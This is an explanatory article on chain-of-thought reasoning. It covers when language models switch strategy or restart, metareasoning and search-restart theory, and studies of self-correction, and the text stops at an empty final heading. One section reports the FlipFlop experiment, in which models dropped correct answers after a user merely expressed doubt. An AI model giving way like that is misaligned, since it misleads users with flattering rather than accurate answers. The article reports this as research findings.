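# Chain-of-thought reasoning and the problem of knowing when to change strategy

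## Chains of thought, reasoning models and what counts as a change of strategy

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. On hard problems, the first plan often doesn't work. At some point in the chain, the model either continues with its current approach or tries another, and a bad choice can keep it from solving the problem or waste a lot of computation. How well models make this choice depends first of all on how they produce text.

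They produce it one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word: a tokenizer may keep "summer" whole and split "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den", an example that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one, and that token joins the text from which the model computes the next step. The probability of a whole text w₁ … wₖ is therefore a product:

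P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and everything written so far, including mistakes, stands to the right of it. A model can write that an earlier line was wrong, but it cannot delete the line. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of such models, because an early local error can spread through the rest of the reasoning.

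In a puzzle from *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), someone pays $2.50 for a pencil and a pen, and the pencil is $2 dearer. The prompt asks for the price of the pen first and the explanation afterwards. The correct answer is 25 cents, but a model that opens with the tempting 50 cents has that wrong figure in its input throughout the explanation. Zhang, Press and colleagues measured something similar in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with false claims, yet they could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively, when asked about them separately. Lack of knowledge alone therefore doesn't explain these errors, which came partly from starting with a wrong answer.

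A wrong start stays in the model's context but doesn't settle the outcome, though the model can recover only by writing more text. If every token had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the solution, a text of 1,000 tokens would survive about 37% of the time and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. Models now write much longer chains than that and get the right answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) rejects the assumption that errors are independent. It argues that grammar and context nearly determine most tokens, that the outcome depends mostly on a small share of key tokens, and that models routinely revise earlier steps in later text.

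### From prompting to reasoning models

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models do better on multi-step problems if the prompt contains a few worked examples. Most of the arithmetic tests used eight, each with a question, the steps and the answer. In the paper's illustration, a model is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answers 27 when the examples contain only answers, and 9, correctly, when they also contain steps. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the time, while models well below about 100 billion parameters gained nothing. The benefit disappeared when the reasoning came after the answer, as one would expect, because models generate text one token at a time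 and steps can only help an answer that comes after them.

These early chains mostly followed a single line of reasoning. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long chains in which it can also check its work and try alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce what earned higher rewards. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 with *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that o1 had learned, among other things, to try a different approach when the current one isn't working.

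OpenAI published neither the training recipe nor the raw chains. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave outsiders a detailed account of one such recipe. To train a first version, R1-Zero, the company sampled 16 attempts at each question and let fixed rules check the final answer and the format. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

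Leaving the format aside, suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The right ones score about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the right ones and less likely to produce attempts like the wrong ones. This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer, so training favours changes of plan only to the extent that they lead to right answers. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew longer, and an intermediate version produced the much-quoted "aha moment", in which it stopped partway through some algebra to re-evaluate it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a long study of R1's chains of thought, points out that DeepSeek also trained the released R1 on filtered and partly hand-corrected reasoning,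 so some of its habits may come from those examples and not from the reward.

By December 2026 models have gone far beyond competition problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found together with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. By Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he helped change the direction of the search by guiding it from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

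Software gives a more regular measure. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, METR was describing capabilities relevant to AI research as still improving rapidly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

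A model probably couldn't finish work of that length without ever dropping a plan. It is still unclear how well models change course and what they lose by doing so. They may do it better on some tasks than on others, because choosing a new approach can be a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found models weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding, and that its staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. However, much of the detailed evidence on switching comes from small or older open models, whose chains of thought researchers can read in full, so the figures may not apply to larger or newer models.

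### Four acts in one algebra problem

Two numbers add up to 10 and multiply to 20. What is the sum of their cubes?

One strategy is to find the numbers and cube them. If one number is x and the other is 10 − x, setting their product equal to 20 gives x² − 10x + 20 = 0. Another strategy is to use the identity x³ + y³ = (x + y)³ − 3xy(x + y), which gives 1000 − 600 = 400 in one line without finding the numbers. If a model sets out to find the numbers, its trace, the complete written chain for this problem, might contain the following.

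| Act | In the trace | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a slip | The model writes the last term of the equation as −20, then changes it to +20 | One line |
| Backtracking within a strategy | It tries to factor the equation in whole numbers, finds no pair that works, goes back to the equation and applies the quadratic formula | The way of finding the numbers |
| Checking a result | It gets 5 + √5 and 5 − √5 and confirms that they add up to 10 and multiply to 20 | Nothing, since the check succeeds |
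| Switching strategy | With two awkward cubes ahead, it drops the numbers and uses the identity | The plan for the whole problem |

Only the switch is a change of strategy, and it happens even though nothing has gone wrong. The cubes are 200 + 80√5 and 200 − 80√5, which also add up to 400, so the first plan would have reached the same answer with more work and more chances for error. Whether a move counts as backtracking or switching depends on how broadly one describes a plan. Someone who regards factoring as a strategy would count the move to the quadratic formula as a switch. Here, a strategy is the general plan for the problem, so that move is backtracking within the same strategy.

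The distinction matters because experiments often measure one of the other acts, or a mixture. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) give a much-used definition of backtracking as the explicit revision of an approach when the model detects an error. They look for passages that contradict and replace earlier steps. The corrected sign in the algebra problem could fit that description, but the switch to the identity might not, because it corrects no error.

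Keyword counts are cruder. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) counts "wait", "alternatively" and "let me start over" in one backtracking total, and also lists "alternatively" under exploration. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) combines admitted errors, re-reading the problem, missed details and changes of strategy in one count, but excludes comparisons between two valid paths, so it might well not count the switch in the algebra problem. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) comes closer to identifying changes of strategy, because its instructions for the model judge (a language model that labels another model's output) require an error or dead end followed by a different approach.

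Some annotation schemes do separate these acts. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) distinguishes checking a result from abandoning a failed line, and *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) also distinguishes proposing a new angle from working one out. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) comes closest to isolating changes of strategy. It uses three model judges to label each sentence, with a category for strategy shifting separate from self-correction, verification and expressions of doubt. Even with a separate category, the counts can be inaccurate. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) has a keyword list for strategy switching that includes "greedy" and "binary search", which a model may write without switching strategy, and the paper treats the resulting counts as auxiliary evidence. A finding that "backtracking"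 helps may therefore have little to do with switching, depending on which of these definitions it uses.

Real traces mix these acts. Marjanović and colleagues reproduce one in which R1 had to count the ways of seating eight people at a round table with three friends side by side. R1 first treated the friends as one block and got the correct answer, 720. It then tried fixing one friend's seat and got 240, because it counted only the seatings with that friend in the middle. By the thirteenth cycle of reasoning it was going over the 240 again, in the eighteenth it dropped a half-formed formula, and in the twentieth it arrived at 480. Marjanović and colleagues call a new approach that the model follows through a "re-bloom", a return to old ground "rumination", and a new idea that it soon drops an "abandonment". Re-blooms are the closest of these to a change of strategy, and in this trace they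 led R1 away from the correct answer.

### The parts of the decision

Changing strategy well involves noticing a problem, judging whether it means the plan can't work, choosing an alternative, and carrying it out without being influenced by the failed attempt. A model can do some of these steps well and others badly, and a single score for "self-correction" doesn't show which.

Research on self-correction, in which a model revises its own work, has concentrated on whether models notice errors. In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the usual design as an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. Correction is intrinsic if the same model does all three steps without outside information. They identify the feedback step as the bottleneck. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen,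 Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had already tested separately whether models could find the first mistake in a trace and whether they could repair it once told where it was. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tests whether models can find errors when given a reference solution. These studies all concern errors in existing text, but a plan can be failing without containing any error. In the algebra problem, for example, the only warning is that the expressions are getting worse.

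A chain of thought can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. Annotators found mistakes in 294 of Tyen and colleagues' 300 traces on logical deduction puzzles, yet 45 of the 300 ended in the right answer, so at least 39 of those 45 contained a mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proposes that, for most language tasks, an error counts once the model has committed to a meaning from which it can no longer recover the target. A wrong sign seldom makes a plan unrecoverable in this way. The mistake-finding test does not measure whether a model can tell if an error is fatal, because it scores only whether the model names the first faulty step.

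Researchers pay even less attention to how a model chooses an alternative. An experiment that compares the refined response with the initial one scores a better answer the same way whether the model rewrote one line or found a new method. It also cannot show whether the model passed over a better plan.

The standard design also doesn't isolate the last part, carrying out the new plan without influence from the old one. In the three-stage design that Kamoi and colleagues describe, the model writes its refinement with the initial response still in its input, so the score already reflects any influence from the failed attempt. Separating that influence from the model's ability to carry out the new plan requires a comparison with a fresh start. The model cannot arrange this within a single chain, but a harness, the software that builds the model's prompts and runs it in a loop, can pose the problem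 again without the failed attempt.

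## The choice between continuing and switching

Suppose a model is partway through a problem, has a limited number of tokens left, and can decide only once whether to switch strategies. It should continue if its current strategy is more likely than the best alternative to reach the right answer with the remaining tokens, some of which the alternative would need for setup. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studies a related choice, in which adopting a new family of hypotheses has an immediate downside and a benefit that builds up over the remaining time, so a change that is worth making early may not be worth making near the end.

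Usually the model can also reconsider later. Another thousand tokens may show whether the strategy works, and the model can still switch after that. Let V(s, b) be the best achievable chance of success when the trace is in state s and b tokens remain. Let A(b − k) be the alternative's chance after a switch that costs k tokens, and let w be the number of tokens until the next decision. Then

V(s, b) = max { A(b − k), E[V(s′, b − w)] }

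where E averages over the states s′ that the trace might be in by then. The second term is the value of continuing, and it includes the chance to switch later.

### An example with a milestone

In this invented example, a model's current strategy is sound with probability 0.6. A sound strategy always succeeds if the model keeps it, and an unsound one never does. A sound strategy has a 0.8 probability of producing a milestone, such as a lemma that simplifies the problem, within 2,000 tokens. An unsound strategy never produces the milestone. The alternative strategy succeeds with probability 0.4, and the model has enough tokens left to try it later.

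The milestone appears in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of cases, and the model then continues and is certain to succeed. In the remaining 52%, the strategy may still be sound, but the probability that it is has fallen to 0.12 / 0.52, or about 23%. The alternative's 40% chance of success is now higher, so the model should switch.

| Policy | Calculation | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 0.6 | 60% |
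| Always switch at once | 0.4 | 40% |
| Switch if no milestone appears | 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.4 | About 69% |
| The same, but the model wrongly sees half of the missing milestones as reached | 0.48 + 0.26 × 0.23 + 0.26 × 0.4 | About 64% |

A reliable check raises the success rate 8.8 percentage points above that of never switching, and the weak check raises it by half as much. If the model missed a third of the warnings, the same share of its own false claims that ChatGPT failed to recognize in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, it would solve about 66% of the problems.

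In this example, a missing milestone is evidence only against the current strategy. In practice, it may also suggest that the problem is harder than it looked, which would lower the alternative's chance of success too. If that chance fell below 23%, for this reason or because too few tokens were left, the model would do better to stay with its current strategy, even though that strategy is probably unsound.

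### The value of computation

Rational metareasoning, the general theory behind this example, treats each piece of thinking as an action that uses resources and has an expected benefit. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1960s work on the value of information. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald used it to decide which moves a game program should examine. Their Othello program soundly beat a standard search that used the same evaluation function, while examining significantly fewer positions.

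*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives a one-step version for reasoning models:

mVOC(sₜ) = E[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) | sₜ] − κ

Here mVOC is the marginal value of computation, V is the value of the best decision available in a state, and κ is the penalty for one more unit of thinking. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the resulting rule, which is to perform the computation with the highest value and stop thinking when none has a positive value. In the milestone example, the check raises V from 0.6 to 0.688 on average, so it is worth making if the penalty for 2,000 tokens is less than 8.8 percentage points of success.

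A check is useful only if one of its possible results would change the decision. Suppose a sound strategy reached the milestone within 2,000 tokens only half the time. A missing milestone would then leave a 43% chance that the strategy was sound, and the model should continue whether or not it reached the milestone. Missing a second milestone of the same kind would lower that chance to 27%, and a model that switched only after missing both would solve 67% of problems. Each check looks useless if the model considers only one step ahead, but together they add 7 percentage points. Hay and colleagues show that one-step policies tend to stop computing too early for this reason. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore gives a full definition of the value of computation that assumes the agent continues optimally afterward and also subtracts the cost of all later steps.

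The tokens already used don't appear in any of these formulas. Hay and colleagues prove that the value of a policy from a given state is the expected quality of the final decision minus a penalty for the computations still to come. The model can't recover earlier tokens by continuing, so they shouldn't count in favour of the current strategy. They do matter indirectly, because they have reduced the remaining budget and may have produced partial results that shorten the work ahead. A long stretch without progress is also evidence against the strategy. But two models with the same prospects and the same remaining budget should make the same choice, even if one has used 500 tokens and the other 50,000.

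Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, derive a stopping rule for models that repeatedly revise code. After each round, software tests the code and keeps the best version so far, and a policy decides whether to pay for another revision. If improvements shrink as the score rises, the best policy is to stop once the score passes a single threshold, however many rounds the model has used. They tested the rule with Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1 on 50 coding problems. After subtracting costs, the threshold did better than every fixed number of rounds from one to six, and the best fixed number depended on how much weight they gave to code quality. Deciding when to stop is easier in this setting than deciding when to change strategy inside a chain of thought, because the tests come from outside the model and a bad revision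 wastes only money.

Most other recent applications also deal with when to stop reasoning. *OS-Pruner* (2026) trains a small add-on to extend a chain only while the expected improvement justifies the extra length. *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much perfect timing would help by cutting traces off at every sentence and choosing the best cut in hindsight. Average accuracy rose by 8% and the models used 72% fewer thinking tokens. These figures are an upper limit, because no real policy can choose in hindsight.

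*MetaCtrl* (2026) comes closer to the choice between strategies, because its controller can redirect the reasoning as well as continue or end it. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent that makes such choices explicitly outperformed direct control in every matched comparison at the main budgets, across four benchmarks and three frontier models. That agent also reuses earlier results and judges its own work more reliably, so the gain can't be attributed to better-timed switches alone.

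### Restarts in search algorithms

Computer scientists have studied a simpler form of the problem for decades. A randomised search program may solve the same problem in a second on one run and take hours on the next. If a run hasn't finished after some time t, should one let it continue or start again with new random choices? Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, gives a test due to van Moorsel and Wolter. If T is the solving time, restarts can reduce the average time if, for some t,

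E[T − t | T > t] > E[T]

In words, a run that has already lasted for time t must have a longer expected wait ahead of it than a fresh run. The Weibull distribution, a common model of solving times, shows all three possibilities:

Pr(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−(t/a)ᵏ)

The number a sets the time scale and k sets the shape. If k is below 1, the longer a run has lasted, the less likely it is to finish in the next moment, so restarts help. If k equals 1, the process is memoryless, meaning that the time already spent does not affect how much time is likely to remain, and restarts make no difference. If k is above 1, a run becomes more likely to finish in the next moment the longer it has lasted, and restarting loses that progress.

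The gains from restarting can be very large when solving times have a heavy tail, with very long runs much more common than under an exponential distribution. As an extreme case, suppose 60% of runs take one minute and the rest take 1,000 minutes. The average is about 400 minutes, but stopping every run after one minute and trying again reduces the expected total to less than two minutes. *Bayes DistNet* (2020) explains how such tails arise in programs that assign values to variables one after another. An early mistake can send the program down a long branch that contains no solution. Gomes, Selman and Kautz reported in 1998 that randomisation with restarts could speed up such programs by several orders of magnitude.

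Restarts can also do harm. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) reports that on one family of puzzles, the Market Split Problem, every search method tested performed worse with restarts. Lorenz shows that a badly chosen restart time can be worse than never restarting, especially when solving times vary little.

Choosing a good restart time requires knowing how solving times are distributed. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) found a schedule that doesn't need this information. It runs the program for the following multiples of some base time:

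1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

To extend the schedule, one repeats everything up to and including the largest number so far, then adds twice that number. The first 15 runs are eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length receives the same total time. If the best restart strategy for a known distribution of run times has an expected time of ℓ, this schedule's expected time is at most of the order of ℓ log ℓ. *Restart Strategy Selection using Machine Learning Techniques* (2009) explains that no schedule that works without knowing the distribution can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

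The guarantee is relative to the best restart strategy, and the schedule can still be slower than letting the program run without restarts. In an example from *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023), a program always needs 8 units of time. The schedule spends 24 units on shorter runs before it allows a long enough one, so it finishes after 32. Some knowledge of the problem helps. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) found that restarting after a fixed time was on average 2.7 times as fast as Luby's schedule. *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (2013) proposes monitoring each run and setting the cutoff based on how the run is going, which is close to the milestone check.

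### What changes when a language model restarts

Luby's guarantee applies to algorithms whose runs are independent and always give a correct answer when they finish. A language model can finish with a wrong answer and stop as if the problem were solved. Within a single chain, a failed attempt also stays in the context, so the next attempt isn't independent of it. *Restart Strategy Selection using Machine Learning Techniques* notes a similar limitation for logic solvers that keep what they have learnt across restarts. Those solvers keep only valid deductions, whereas a model's failed attempt may contain many false ones. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), even a summary of an abandoned attempt tended to lead a coding agent back to the same faulty reasoning.

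Even if a harness opens a new chain, the model may choose the same strategy again. The budget also differs, because the theory allows any number of restarts and minimises expected time, while a model with a token limit needs to maximise its chance of success within that limit.

Reasoning lengths seem to have heavy tails in some settings. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) measured response lengths in models that read long passages as images. DeepSeek responses still unfinished after 256 tokens ran for another 1,200 on average, and those unfinished after 8,000 ran for another 3,500. This pattern doesn't by itself show that restarts help, because a mixture of easy and hard questions would produce it even if restarts did nothing for any single question. When the tested models retried a question that had produced one of the longest tenth of responses, the new response was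 equally long 43% to 58% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. A restart would therefore often run into the same difficulty.

Some partial traces are still worth more than others. *ExTra* (2026) points out that the success rate of a fresh start is the average success rate over all the partial traces that the model might write:

p₀ = E[q(partial trace)]

Here q is the chance of success when the model continues from a given partial trace. Unless every partial trace is equally good, some give a better chance of success than a fresh start and others give a worse one. The hard part is telling whether a particular trace is better or worse.

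Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, studied this choice using 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5. After 20,000 tokens, their predictors did no better than chance at telling successful runs from failed ones on the same task. They then replayed the runs with a total limit of 75,000 tokens, replacing each run that scored below the median with another recorded attempt. For Qwen3-Coder, this lowered the share of solved tasks from 46.2% to 41.5%. A replacement had only 55,000 tokens left, so one that needed 60,000 would fail even though it would have fit within the full limit. Continuing solved more tasks at lower cost in 216 of 224 configurations. The predictors used action counts, text features and a small monitoring model, so a strong model judging its own work might do better.

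*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) found a similar result in mathematics with two small open models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B. Continuing a partial trace beat a fresh start with the same total number of tokens in all nine exact comparisons. These all used Ministral traces that had already reached a point from which the model usually succeeded, so they favour continuing and provide little evidence about traces that are going badly.

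### Why no fixed rule suits every problem

Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, explain some of these differences by separating the discovery of a workable strategy from its execution. They divide the budget into blocks of 200,000 tokens. If α is the chance of finding a workable strategy in any block, and ε(ℓ) is the chance of completing it within ℓ blocks, then the chance of solving the problem within K blocks is

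s(K) = Σₖ α(1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ ε(K − k + 1), for k from 1 to K

With α = 0.2, if a strategy always works within the block where it is found, one two-block attempt and two separate one-block attempts both have a 36% chance of success. If only half of the found strategies are complete after one block but all are complete after two, the single attempt has a 28% chance and the separate attempts 19%. If the unfinished half never succeed, the single attempt has an 18% chance and the separate attempts still have 19%. These cases correspond to the three shapes of the Weibull distribution.

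On 57 olympiad problems, the better policy differed between models. The table shows how many successes each policy lost in the next block, compared with the better choice for each problem, out of 171 attempts per model.

| Model | Always continue | Always restart | Rule fitted to each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 | 2.29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 | 0.76 |
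| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 | 1.38 |

Opus often needed several blocks to carry out a strategy even when Hasan and colleagues supplied one, which helps explain why restarting set it back more. The differences are small except for Muse's, and some may be due to chance because there were only three attempts per problem. The fitted rule also relied on runs in which the models received a sketch of a correct solution, which isn't available for an unsolved problem.

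Even for a single model, the right moment to switch depends on how long sound strategies take on the problem at hand. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007) notes that the distribution of these times is usually unknown and can differ between problems. With a fixed limit, the model abandons every sound strategy that needs more time, and on other problems it wastes tokens on a plan that won't work. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) found that always restarting a coding agent at step 10 lowered its expected success rate by 7 points. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that if stopping is better in one state and continuing is better in another, the best policy has to depend on the state.

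The milestone rule depends on the content of the trace, but its 2,000-token deadline is also specific to one problem. If sound strategies reached the milestone by that deadline less than about 56% of the time, missing it would no longer be enough reason to switch.

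## Revising a finished answer

Once a model has finished an answer, the decision to keep or replace it is simpler than the decision to change strategy partway through. Researchers have also studied it far more, because they can score the answer before and after revision. The standard experiment tests intrinsic correction, in which researchers prompt the model to review its answer and answer again without telling it whether the first answer was right.

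Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment on four models of the time in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They used word problems from GSM8K, multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA, and 100 questions from HotpotQA that require combining several facts. On the first two tests, GPT-3.5 answered every question and the other models answered random samples of 200. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

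| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
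| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Some of these losses are small, such as GPT-4-Turbo's fall from 91.5% to 90%, which is three questions out of 200. But no model gained on any test, including HotpotQA, where GPT-4 stayed at 49% after one review and fell to 43% after two. On the word problems, GPT-3.5's prompt was to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. But GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also lost accuracy with a neutral prompt that described the answer as possibly right or wrong. Two other wordings didn't produce a gain either.

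Earlier papers had reported large gains from similar procedures. Huang and colleagues found that two of these procedures, RCI and Reflexion, used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so the model never changed an answer that was already right. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Random guessing would produce most of that gain, because the questions have five options, and making up to two random guesses among the untried options for each wrong answer would give about 88%.

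Other gains came from weak comparisons. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers, they reached 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Another task required the model to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them. The earlier work reported that review raised coverage from 44% to 67%. With a clearer first prompt, Huang and colleagues got 82% without review and 75% with it.

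### Repairs and damage

A change in accuracy combines two effects. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and b the share of right answers that it damages. Then

change in accuracy = r(1 − a) − ba

Review improves accuracy only if r(1 − a) is larger than ba, where a is the model's initial accuracy, r is the share of wrong answers it repairs, and b is the share of right answers it damages. Suppose a model gets 80% of its first answers right, repairs 20% of the wrong ones and damages 6% of the right ones. It gains 0.20 × 20 = 4.0 percentage points and loses 0.06 × 80 = 4.8, so review makes it slightly worse, even though the repair rate is more than three times the damage rate. With the same two rates, review would help any model whose initial accuracy was below about 77%. At an initial accuracy of 95%, the repair rate has to be more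 than 19 times the damage rate.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses this identity to re-examine GPT-4's result on GSM8K, where its right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200 after one review. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the review must have damaged between eight and 17 right answers, or 4% to 9% of the 191. The repair rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. The published totals therefore show that GPT-4 changed too many right answers, but not whether it was bad at repairing wrong ones.

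### Finding an error and repairing it

To test finding mistakes separately from repairing them, Tyen and colleagues collected 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. Human annotators labeled four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly about where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best of five models, located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53% of traces.

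To test repair, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. PaLM 2 wrote a different version of that step and finished the solution from there. This repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the location was random. Supplying a location also reveals that there is a mistake, so PaLM 2 didn't have to detect the mistake or locate it.

Even then it damaged up to 11% of the right answers, because the model had sometimes reached the right answer despite a mistake, and rewriting the step changed that answer. On the shuffled objects, the repair rate was 43.9% and the damage rate 6.7%. At those rates, a first accuracy of 50% would rise to 68.6%, but 99% would fall to 92.8%. The damage rate is based on only three damaged answers in 45 traces, so the 92.8% figure is very uncertain.

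A model's own guess about where the error is helps much less. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested three older models on harder GSM8K problems. When Li included the model's guess in the prompt, the repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. It rose for DeepSeek-Chat, but only from five to eight of 30 errors. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% of its wrong answers as wrong, yet it repaired 29% of them when asked to check its work. A model can apparently repair an answer without finding the error, by solving the problem again correctly.

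### When a user expresses doubt

In the FlipFlop experiment from *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), a simulated user asked models to reconsider their answers. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Gemini Pro, answered questions from seven classification tasks. The user then challenged every answer, right or wrong, so the challenge gave no information about which answers needed changing. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

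All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the changes weren't random. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But its first answers were right 88% of the time on average, so at those rates it would change a right answer on about 9% of questions and could correct a wrong one on at most 3.5%.

Asking "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8 points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23. Outside an experiment, a user who disagrees may well have a good reason, so giving way isn't always a mistake. Still, these results make it hard to tell whether a model that changes its answer after a review prompt has found an error or is responding to the doubt in the prompt.

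### Feedback from outside the model

Outside feedback improves revision mainly by lowering the damage rate, the share of correct answers that revision makes wrong. If a model's programs are run against a complete set of tests and only those that fail are revised, the damage rate is zero and any repair is a net gain. Error messages can also raise the repair rate, the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, because they show what went wrong. A proof checker likewise prevents damage to correct formal proofs. Incomplete tests are less safe because a wrong program that passes them is never revised.

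In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction works well when reliable outside feedback is available. They found no earlier work that showed success on general tasks with feedback from a prompted model.

Unreliable outside feedback can make a model's answers worse. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems from Mistral, another small model. Llama corrected 32 of its wrong answers but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 answers and made 10 wrong. Llama was the more accurate model on these problems, so its solutions were worth following more often.

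The model also has to be able to use the feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on writing texts that met exact requirements, such as a word count. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the requirements in 99.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, and the small Qwen3 1.7B in 17.4%. Better first drafts don't fully explain such differences. Starting from the same drafts, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 85% of cases and the larger Qwen3 14B in 16%.

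Tool use seems to be harder. The *CCTU* benchmark (2026) tests models on calling software tools under complex constraints. After detailed feedback, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65% of its errors, more than any other model tested, and OpenAI's o3 corrected 19%.

### Tests on newer models

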